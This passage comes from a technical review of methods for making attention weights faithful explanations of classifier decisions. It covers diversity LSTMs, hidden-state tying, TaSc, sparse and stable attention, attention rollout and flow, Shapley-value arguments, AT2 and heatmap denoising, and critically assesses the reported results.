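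Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of both new models much more than those of the ordinary LSTM. Decisions also flipped sooner when the researchers erased hidden states in order of attention. But both tests act on hidden states, and low conicity does not guarantee that a hidden state represents the word at its position. Suppose an encoder reads "a dull film" and moves the content of "dull" to the next position. The contributions of the three positions are then 0, −0.5 and −3. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the logit is −1.65, as in the original example. The contributions are as varied as before and erasure ranks the positions correctly, but the heatmap highlights "film" instead of "dull".

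Mohankumar and colleagues also trained an extractor for each model to find a short set of words from which that model could still predict the label. The share of attention on these words rose from 35% to 62% on SST and from 47% to 76% on IMDB, even though the extracts became shorter. On Amazon, it rose only from 35% to 40% while the extracts grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so attention per extracted word fell.

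The heatmaps also became more plausible. The share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models and preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 72% of Yelp reviews, 62% of SNLI pairs and 99% of the simplest bAbI questions.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder work on the link between a hidden state and its word directly. They argue that a classifier has no reason to preserve each word, because training rewards it only for the label. Tutek and Šnajder try four remedies on bidirectional LSTMs, where e_t is the vector of word t:

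- Concatenation attaches e_t to the hidden state.
- A residual connection adds e_t to the hidden state.
- Tying adds the loss (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖², which penalises the distance between each hidden state and its word vector.
- Masked-word training hides 15% of the words and makes the encoder predict them from the hidden states, alongside the classification task.

The table gives F1 with the learned weights (additive attention, average of five runs), followed by the points lost when the researchers shuffled those weights.

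| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 5.0 | 83.7 / 4.7 | 83.5 / 18.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 3.9 | 95.9 / 2.6 | 95.0 / 14.6 | 95.2 / 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 14.1 | 91.3 / 28.2 | 91.4 / 43.2 | 91.5 / 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 13.4 | 88.3 / 14.0 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 87.5 / 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 / 22.4 | 92.8 / 22.2 | 91.3 / 27.6 | 89.7 / 37.7 |

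Tying lowers F1 by about a point at most and makes the predictions depend much more on how attention is distributed. Concatenation has little effect except on 20 Newsgroups. The residual connection performs similarly, even though it preserves words very well. On SST, it raised the estimated mutual information between frequent words and their hidden states from 2.32 to 5.06, slightly more than tying did (4.87). A hidden state can evidently retain information about its own word and still carry evidence from all the others. Unlike the residual connection, tying also penalises whatever the encoder adds to the word.

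Tutek and Šnajder checked this by passing each hidden state through the output layer alone, which gives the prediction the model would make if that position had all the attention. In the ordinary model, most positions in an example sentence gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, much like the contributions of −1.7, −1.6 and −1.65 in the mixed version of "a dull film". Averaged over SST, the probability was 0.71 in the ordinary model, 0.69 with the residual connection and 0.59 with tying. Neutral words should be close to 0.5, so tying brings the model closer to one where only a few words provide the evidence.

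Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. An adversary copying the masked-word model had to change the predictions more for the same change in attention, except at one point on the diabetes data. They draw few conclusions from this, because an adversary that must reproduce the original model's mistakes has little freedom to find other patterns, and because nobody can say whether a different heatmap is wrong without knowing which words are relevant.

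Tutek and Šnajder treat fragility as an argument for interpretability because it leaves fewer alternative heatmaps for the same prediction. That is reasonable, but a model can depend heavily on its attention and still put it on the wrong words. They did not test this by removing words from the input. The benefit of tying may also shrink in deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling lowered the tied model's score by 43 points with one LSTM layer but by only 21 with three. With masked-word training, the drop instead grew from 27 points with one layer to 85 with three.

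### Multiplying attention by a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the encoder alone and add a score that can't depend on context. In the method they call TaSc, for task-scaling, the weighted sum becomes

c = α_1s_1h_1 + … + α_Ts_Th_T,

where s_t depends only on which word stands at position t. The simplest version learns one number u for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by it and adds up the elements of the result. A second version learns a separate weight for each element of the vector, and a third applies a small convolution to the scaled vector. The simplest version lowered F1 by at most 0.02 for any combination of encoder, attention formula and dataset.

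Chrysostomou and Aletras tested it by removing words from the input. The table shows the simplest version, averaged over five datasets and two attention formulas. The first two result columns give the fraction of words removed before the decision flips, and the last two give the percentage of decisions that flip when only the top word is removed.

| Encoder | Fraction, attention | Fraction, attention × gradient | Top word, attention | Top word, attention × gradient |
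|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 | 4.8 → 6.2 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| LSTM | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 | 6.2 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 12.8 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 | 6.2 → 5.7 | 8.3 → 14.2 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 9.3 → 6.2 | 13.9 → 14.7 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 8.0 → 6.0 | 13.7 → 14.6 |

Most of TaSc's improvement is in attention multiplied by its gradient, while raw attention gets worse at finding the most important word with every encoder except BERT. This is because, with a linear output layer, position t now adds α_t s_t v_t to the logit, so a heatmap of α_t leaves out two factors instead of one. The model can give a word a large weight and then cancel it with a score s_t near zero, or reverse its effect with a negative score. Multiplying by the gradient restores both factors, since the derivative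 of the logit with respect to α_t is s_t v_t.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that TaSc explanations beat leave-one-out, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients in 40 of 50 cases. But they tested their own method on TaSc models and the other three on ordinary models. When they applied the other methods to TaSc models, those methods usually needed fewer removals as well. As with SaLoss, the training may simply have made decisions easier to flip.

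### Sparse attention

A softmax gives every word some weight, so even a sharp heatmap has a long tail. Replacing it with a function that can output zeros seems an obvious way to get a short list of reasons. Sparsemax does this by choosing the distribution p closest to the vector of scores s:

sparsemax(s) = the p that minimises ‖p − s‖².

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero. For the scores that give "a dull film" softmax weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the sparsemax weights are 0, 0.76 and 0.24. A related function, sparsegen, minimises ‖p − s‖² − λ‖p‖² in its basic form. This is the same as dividing the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so raising λ towards 1 produces more zeros.

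In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the words that keep nonzero attention weight are the important ones. They trained LSTMs and two-layer Transformers on three datasets and computed Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradient scores, both for the input words and for the hidden states. Each cell shows the change in τ from softmax to sparsemax.

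| Dataset | LSTM, words | LSTM, hidden states | Transformer, words | Transformer, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

Sparse attention identifies the important hidden states almost perfectly in the LSTMs, but it is usually no better at identifying the important words. The LSTM on SST is the exception. A zero weight means only that the output layer does not use that position's hidden state. If the encoder has copied "dull" into the hidden state of "film", the word can still decide the prediction even when the attention layer gives "dull" a weight of zero.

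Zero weights inflate even the near-perfect agreement on hidden states. Changing a hidden state with zero weight normally has no effect, so its importance is zero too. Suppose 10 of the 179 positions in a review have non-zero weights. Then 1,690 pairs contain one zero and one non-zero position, and the rankings by weight and by importance order all of these pairs the same way. Only 45 pairs contain two non-zero positions. The version of τ that Meister and colleagues use discounts ties, so it would be about 0.95 even if the two rankings put the ten positions in opposite orders.

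Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may push the encoder to spread information over more positions, but their measurements give this little support. They measured how evenly the input words influence each hidden state, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). Sparsemax lowered this measure slightly in five of six comparisons, but it stayed between 0.46 and 0.91, so the hidden states still mixed many words. The paper is also inconsistent about how sparser attention affects the importance of the input words. Meister and colleagues write that importance becomes less concentrated, but their table shows a negative correlation between λ and the spread of importance, which means it becomes more concentrated. Neither point affects their main conclusion that they found no reason to believe sparse attention makes a model more interpretable, though they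 cite a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help an explanation method.

Sparsity is more promising when it applies to every layer of a Transformer. Words in a Transformer exchange information only through attention. If no chain of non-zero weights leads from a word to the output, that word can affect the output only by influencing the weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse while keeping its original training loss steady. Computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections, but the paper warns against treating these simpler circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the need to fine-tune a trained model a drawback.

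### Stable attention

Attention weights can change a lot when a model has a new random seed or when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, argue that this instability is what keeps attention from being faithful. They look for a replacement w̃ for the ordinary weights w that satisfies three conditions for every text x:

- Similar predictions: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ.
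- Similar heatmaps: the k most heavily weighted words under w̃ and w overlap by at least a fraction β.
- Stability: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every change δ no larger than R.

Here y is the model's output, and D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between two outputs. Gradient descent can't optimise the overlap directly, so training uses the distance between the two sets of weights on their top k words. Each training step also searches for the most damaging δ and reduces its effect.

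The stability condition rewards models whose predictions stay the same when the attention weights change, which Jain and Wallace, Mohankumar and colleagues, and Tutek and Šnajder all count against attention. Hu and colleagues write that R would ideally be infinite and α zero, but then no change to the weights could affect the output, and the heatmap would have nothing to do with the decision. The mixed version of "a dull film" comes close to this ideal. Stability under small changes is easier to defend, since similar inputs should normally have similar explanations.

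Requiring similar heatmaps doesn't help either, because any mistakes in the ordinary ranking then carry over to w̃. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the results. When Hu and colleagues replaced one word of an SST sentence with a synonym, BERT's ordinary attention changed by a JS divergence of 0.315, nearly half the maximum, while SEAT's changed by 0.0000016. Weights that matched the ordinary ones on every text would usually have to change with them. Equal weights on every word would also be perfectly stable, so they would have made a useful control.

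F1 on SST fell only from 0.912 to 0.907, and SEAT improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency for BERT on all four datasets tested. These scores could be evidence of faithfulness, but their scale is unclear because some comprehensiveness values exceed 6, and comprehensiveness is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

#### The vision version and its reproduction

The same researchers applied the idea to images in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023). Their method, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. They call attention faithful if, for every image within distance R of the original, the most highlighted regions stay mostly the same and the prediction changes little. A model that always highlighted the centre of the image would fully meet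 the first requirement.

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments. They altered the images slightly to mislead the model, then compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects. Smoothing raised the pixel accuracy of the main explanation method from 0.73 to 0.77, close to the originally reported increase from 0.73 to 0.76. For raw attention, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.67 in one Transformer but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.60 in another. Running the method took about ten hours instead of one.

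Several baselines did worse than in the original paper, and the researchers never received its current code. They point out that almost every score in the original table differs from its neighbours by a fixed step, such as 0.02, a pattern that doesn't appear in their own results.

Matching an object's outline tests plausibility. Smoothing also helped in a second experiment, which removed pixels in order of importance and is closer to a test of faithfulness.

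Kurek and colleagues examined two theorems and could not verify either as originally stated. The first is that the predicted class can't change if γ is at or below a certain bound. This fails when γ equals the bound, because the two most likely classes can then tie, but the theorem holds if γ is strictly below the bound. The second gives the amount of noise that guarantees stable attention. They found its proof insufficient, partly because it relies on an undefined condition called utility robustness.

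Their corrected version of this theorem also contains an error. The proof shows that the divergence between the results for two images is at most αR²/(2σ²), where σ is the size of the noise and α is now a parameter of the divergence. More noise therefore gives more stability, and the proof correctly requires σ² to exceed two bounds. In the printed theorem, σ² must instead be no greater than the larger of the two bounds, which would allow almost no noise.

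Even with the inequality corrected, the theorem guarantees only stability. Kurek and colleagues say they would rather call such a model robust than faithful.

### Does training attention directly close the gap?

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, makes the strongest claim for this kind of training. The paper divides a text into blocks of related words and fine-tunes GPT-2 with the loss

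L = L_LM + Σ λ(ℓ) A_ij d(block(i), block(j)),

where L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, A_ij is the attention from token i to token j in a head of layer ℓ, and the sum covers all heads and layers. The distance d is zero within a block and grows between blocks. In the preferred version, the penalty λ(ℓ) rises as (ℓ/11)⁵ over layers 0 to 11, so it is near zero in the early layers and reaches 1 in the last. Perplexity rises by 4%, from 7.57 to 7.87.

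In every classifier discussed so far, ordinary attention is already part of the mechanism, since α_t multiplies h_t. A gap between explanation and mechanism remains because the weights omit what each hidden state contains and how strongly it affects the output. Diederich's conclusion that "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism" therefore does not follow from the fact that the penalty shapes the attention the model actually uses. Pruthi and colleagues also put attention directly into the training loss, and the resulting weights obscured which words their models were using.

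The design easily allows such a gap. The penalty at layer 5 is only 0.02, so the early layers can mix information from the whole text before the last layers restrict attention. A late head that attends only within its own block could therefore still use information from several sentences earlier.

The restriction is also weak in practice. Diederich's "fidelity" score is the share of attention that respects the blocks and does not measure faithfulness. The score is 0.12 without the penalty and 0.19 in the preferred version. Applying the full penalty to every layer raises it to 0.51 but also raises perplexity by 22%.

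The paper's example sentence is about a neural network that raises a safety alert. In the last layer, 58% of the final full stop's attention goes to the opening block, "The neural network". Diederich takes this to mean that the model bases its decision on the subject of the sentence, but an attention sink is at least as likely an explanation, because that block contains the first token. Erasing the attention or changing the words would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports neither test. *Localist LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by Diederich, proves that attention concentrates on the relevant blocks when the penalty exceeds certain thresholds, but not that the prediction depends on those blocks.

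## Correcting attention scores after training

Retraining or redesigning a classifier changes the model that someone wanted to explain. An alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and compute a better score from the attention weights it already produces. Transformers always need some calculation of this kind, because their many heads and layers give each word many weights instead of one. Averaging over the heads of the last layer produces one number per word, but by that layer each position holds information from many others.

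### Following attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention through the layers. Each layer adds its attention output to the hidden state it received, so a token keeps some of its own content whatever the weights are. To allow for this, they average the layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I:

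A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Row i of W holds the weights that position i gives to all positions, averaged over the heads. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer L down to the first:

R = A_L × A_{L−1} × … × A_1.

Each entry of R is a sum over all routes from a position in the top layer to an input word, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Take a two-layer model and a text of two tokens, a whole-text token and "dull". With a semicolon between rows, let the attention matrices be

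W_1 = [0.2, 0.8; 0.6, 0.4] and W_2 = [0.9, 0.1; 0.5, 0.5].

Averaging with the identity gives

A_1 = [0.6, 0.4; 0.3, 0.7] and A_2 = [0.95, 0.05; 0.25, 0.75],

and the product is

R = A_2A_1 = [0.585, 0.415; 0.375, 0.625].

A heatmap of the last layer would give "dull" a weight of 0.1, because the whole-text token attends mostly to itself there. Rollout gives "dull" 0.415, because the whole-text token had already taken in much of that word's content in the first layer.

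Attention flow treats the same matrices as a network of pipes, with the weights as capacities. A word's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the chosen top position. For "dull", the route through the whole-text token in the middle layer can carry 0.4, the smaller of its two capacities, 0.95 and 0.4. The other route can carry 0.05, so the score is 0.45. The whole-text token's own score is 0.65. The scores need not sum to 1 because each is a separate maximum. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

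Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared last-layer scores with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The mean rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so on this measure, using a different layer would have worked almost as well. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlations with gradients were very low for all three methods, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. That fits the near-zero correlations between rollout and leave-one-out scores that You and colleagues later found in BERT.

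Both methods use only the attention weights, so they treat attention to a sink with a very short value vector as a large transfer of information, and they give the same heatmap for every class. In models that read from left to right, they also favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this first.

### Bringing in the gradient

Multiplying each weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith did for a single attention layer, brings in much of what the weight leaves out. The derivative of a class's logit with respect to a weight depends on the value vector, the later layers and the class. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* builds on a version of this idea by Barkan and colleagues and scores word i by the average, over all heads and layers, of

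α_i × max(0, ∂y/∂α_i),

where α_i is the attention from the whole-text token to word i and y is the logit. Cutting off negative gradients means that evidence against the class scores zero.

On BERT classifiers, this score had a comprehensiveness of 0.227 on SST, 0.236 on IMDB and 0.144 on AG News, compared with 0.134, 0.133 and 0.087 for raw attention from the same token and 0.219, 0.178 and 0.163 for SHAP. SHAP did somewhat better on sufficiency, but it needs many runs of the model, while the gradient score needs one forward and one backward pass. Comprehensiveness also depends on which tokens' attention is counted. Barkan and colleagues' original method, which includes attention from every token, reached only 0.115 on IMDB, below raw attention from the whole-text token.

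Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, combined the two approaches by using the positive part of attention × gradient as the capacities in the flow network. They masked 10 to 90% of the tokens, highest-ranked first. The table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Flow with attention × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
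|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.401 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.350 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so its success at predicting verbs does not carry over to these classifiers. Flow did slightly better than raw attention, and adding the gradient helped much more. But the combined method beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News, and a version of LRP did best on Yelp, with 0.443.

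### Attention flow and Shapley values

Some researchers have instead looked for a mathematical guarantee, using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players, which here are words or hidden states. Each player gets the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. This is the only way to divide the full payoff that gives nothing to players who never add anything, gives interchangeable players equal shares, and makes a player's share in two games added together equal the sum of its shares in each.

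Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every player receives equal attention. Shapley values must sum to the full payoff, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the payoff to be the total attention and each player's value to be the attention it receives. But the weights a position gives to others always sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to any group it joins, and its Shapley value is 1 however much attention it receives. An input word that attends to nothing adds 0, so its Shapley value is 0 even if it receives a lot of attention. Both results contradict the assumption that a player's value is the attention it receives. They say the same reasoning rules out rollout.

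The argument against leave-one-out scores is that they measure only what a word adds when it joins last, while the Shapley value also counts what it adds to smaller groups. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and the payoff is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. If the words are added in random order, each comes before the other half the time and then adds 1, so both Shapley values are 0.5.

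Attention flow passes their test if all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through them. They compute the flow once for the whole network. Players in the same layer do not feed into each other, so blocking one removes only its own flow. A player therefore adds the same amount whichever group it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

The positive result is correct but nearly uninformative, and the negative results are false as stated. Any set of numbers can be Shapley values, because they are the Shapley values of the game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. For example, if the words in "a dull film" have attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, adding "dull" to any group raises the payoff by 0.5, so its Shapley value equals its attention weight. The proof about raw weights does not cover this game because it defines a smaller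 group's payoff as the attention its members give, not the attention they receive. Leave-one-out scores are also Shapley values of such a game, although they usually differ from the Shapley values of the game whose payoff is the model's own output, as the "dreadful" example shows.

How useful the explanation is therefore depends on whether readers want the payoff explained. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct, though they say it reflects the model's confidence. But the calculation uses only attention weights and ignores the output layer, so a word's share of the flow may not match its effect on confidence.

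Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different objection, which is that several patterns of flow can reach the same maximum. If one unit of flow can pass through either of two words, either word can get all the credit. When they built the network in two equivalent ways, the scores differed for every sentence they tried. They add a penalty that keeps each flow away from zero and from its capacity, which leaves a single solution. The objection applies to scores taken from one flow shared among all the words, but not to Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, which use a separate maximum for each word, because each maximum has only one value.

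*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks* also presents its gradient score as a Shapley value, but notes that this only rescales the original scores, because the payoff is a sum. Games based on attention between pairs of words had lower comprehensiveness, for example 0.125 instead of 0.236 on IMDB. The improvement over raw attention evidently came from the gradient, not the game theory.

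The same work adds attention to a method for testing concepts in image models. That method finds a direction in the hidden states that separates, say, striped images from others, and measures how a class's score changes along it. The new version multiplies each image patch's result by the attention the patch receives. This changed the method's scores, but nobody can tell whether it improved them because there is no ground truth for how much a model uses stripes.

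### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let measured removal effects decide how to combine the heads. Their method, AT2, explains text written by a language model. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence in the prompt, is

τ(s) = Σ θ_ℓh a_ℓh(s),

where a_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h of layer ℓ gives to the source while the model writes the passage in question, and θ_ℓh is a learned coefficient for that head.

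To find the coefficients, the researchers take 2,000 training examples and apply 32 random masks to each, with each mask covering half of the sources on average. The mask blocks attention to those sources in every layer, so no other position can pick up their content. For each mask, the researchers record how likely the model still is to write the original passage. They then fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources track this likelihood as closely as possible.

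Random masking handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. In the example with "dreadful" and "awful", each word affects the prediction whenever the mask hides the other, which is half the time, so the training signal credits both words.

The researchers tested AT2 on new examples from three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient score at finding the five most influential sources and at predicting the effects of random removals. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the language model. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients learned on the task itself. For a question about a player's shortest field goal, average attention gave its top score to an apparently arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted tokens related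 to the answer.

This is much better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with human labels, because the scores predict the effects of a specified kind of intervention on texts not used in the fitting. However, the gradient score was a weak baseline because it sums the absolute values of the gradient without multiplying by the input, and the comparison leaves out Integrated Gradients. Masking half of a prompt can also produce text unlike the model's training data.

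*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. For each head, it averages the attention from a span of text to an image region, then uses these averages (1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads) to predict the effect of removing the region. The training data include only examples that the model answered correctly, so the fit excludes the mistakes a developer might most want to understand.

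### Learning from labelled evidence

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a correction called ExpNet on words that people or a language model marked as evidence. ExpNet is a network with 16 hidden units, and BERT stays frozen while ExpNet is trained. For each token, it reads 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between that token and the whole-text token for each of the 12 heads. It then estimates whether a person would mark the token as evidence.

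Mihaila tested ExpNet on each of three tasks (sentiment, hate speech, and grammatical errors in CoLA) after training it on the other two. The table gives F1 for matching the words that human annotators marked.

| Task | Random choice | Best of 12 other methods | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| CoLA | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| HateXplain | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

On CoLA, random choice beat all 12 established methods, and ExpNet's 95% confidence interval starts at 0.389, barely above random. The comparison also favours ExpNet because the number of words it marks can vary from text to text, while the other methods must mark a fixed number. On a measure that uses only the ranking, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

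Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard than removal tests, because those tests damage the text and other parts of the network can make up for the missing words. Removal tests do have these faults, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the classifier. ExpNet learns only from texts that BERT classified correctly, and it learns which attention patterns go with the words people would cite. If BERT based a decision on a stray comma, this training would not teach ExpNet to identify it.

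### Removing noise from a heatmap

Softmax gives every patch of an image some weight, so part of any attention heatmap may be noise. *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping* (Chung and Laletin, 2026) estimates how much attention a patch would receive by chance. The method generates an image of random pixels with the same average colours and spread as the original, runs the Vision Transformer on it and collects the attention scores. A patch's p-value is the share of these chance scores that exceed the patch's own score. The method sets scores with high p-values to zero and keeps the rest.

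The researchers tested the method by pasting squares of random pixels into photographs and measuring how much attention it removed from the squares and how much it left elsewhere. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the squares contain the same kind of noise as the chance images and the researchers excluded photographs in which the square's average attention was far from the chance level.

A significant score means that a patch received more attention than noise would, not that the patch affected the prediction. An attention sink could have a very small p-value while contributing almost nothing to the output. This method can therefore clean up a heatmap, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap is faithful.

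### Maps that help another model translate

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by how much they help a second model. The researchers take a trained translation model, the teacher, and compute a map of how much each source word mattered for each word of the translation. They then feed this map into the attention layers of an untrained student model, both during training and at test time, and measure how well the student translates.

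With maps from the teacher Marian-MT, the most helpful methods were attention, a gradient method applied to the encoder's last layer, and Value Zeroing, which measures how much a token's hidden state changes without another token's value vector. The largest gains were 20.0 BLEU points for translation from German, 28.8 from French and 27.9 from Arabic. With maps from mBART, a larger teacher, Value Zeroing always ranked first. For German, mBART's attention maps made the student worse with three of the four ways of feeding them in.

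Gains of this size are possible because the maps depend on the finished translation, which the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting. The test measures how much information about the translation a map carries in a form the student can use, and attention maps have an advantage because they are fed directly into attention layers. The researchers also trained another Transformer to reproduce the maps, and the maps it reproduced most accurately helped the student most. This is a reason to read the results as a measure of how easily a Transformer can use a map rather than how faithfully the map describes the teacher.

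### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the effort to use attention as an explanation. Researchers who print heatmaps usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended reader is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods, such as gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and removing words, were designed to identify those words. Most of them follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Bastings and Filippova find it odd to grade attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. They also cite work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods aligned words better than attention did, even in translation,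 where attention heatmaps began.

They still consider studying what attention heads do a legitimate goal, and they cite an experiment in which heatmaps from supervised attention helped people finish a task faster. They also concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that removing words creates unnatural texts, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense.

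Their argument is convincing against raw attention weights, but choosing a saliency method is harder than they suggest. In fine-tuned Transformers, ranking by last-layer attention took fewer deletions to flip decisions than ranking by Integrated Gradients, and Integrated Gradients scores barely correlated with leave-one-out scores. The distinction between the two camps has also become less clear, because attention × gradient and AT2 start from attention but take account of the output, as a saliency method should.

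Defenders of attention usually argue that it needs no extra computation, but Bastings and Filippova answer that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which is still very fast. For large language models, the extra computation is no longer trivial. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that on an 8-billion-parameter model, AT2 is about eight times faster than a backward pass and more than twice as fast as a forward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. But fitting its coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate linear model for each example takes 32, so AT2 requires less computation only after about 2,000 explanations. It therefore suits a service that continually cites its sources better than a developer investigating a few puzzling predictions.
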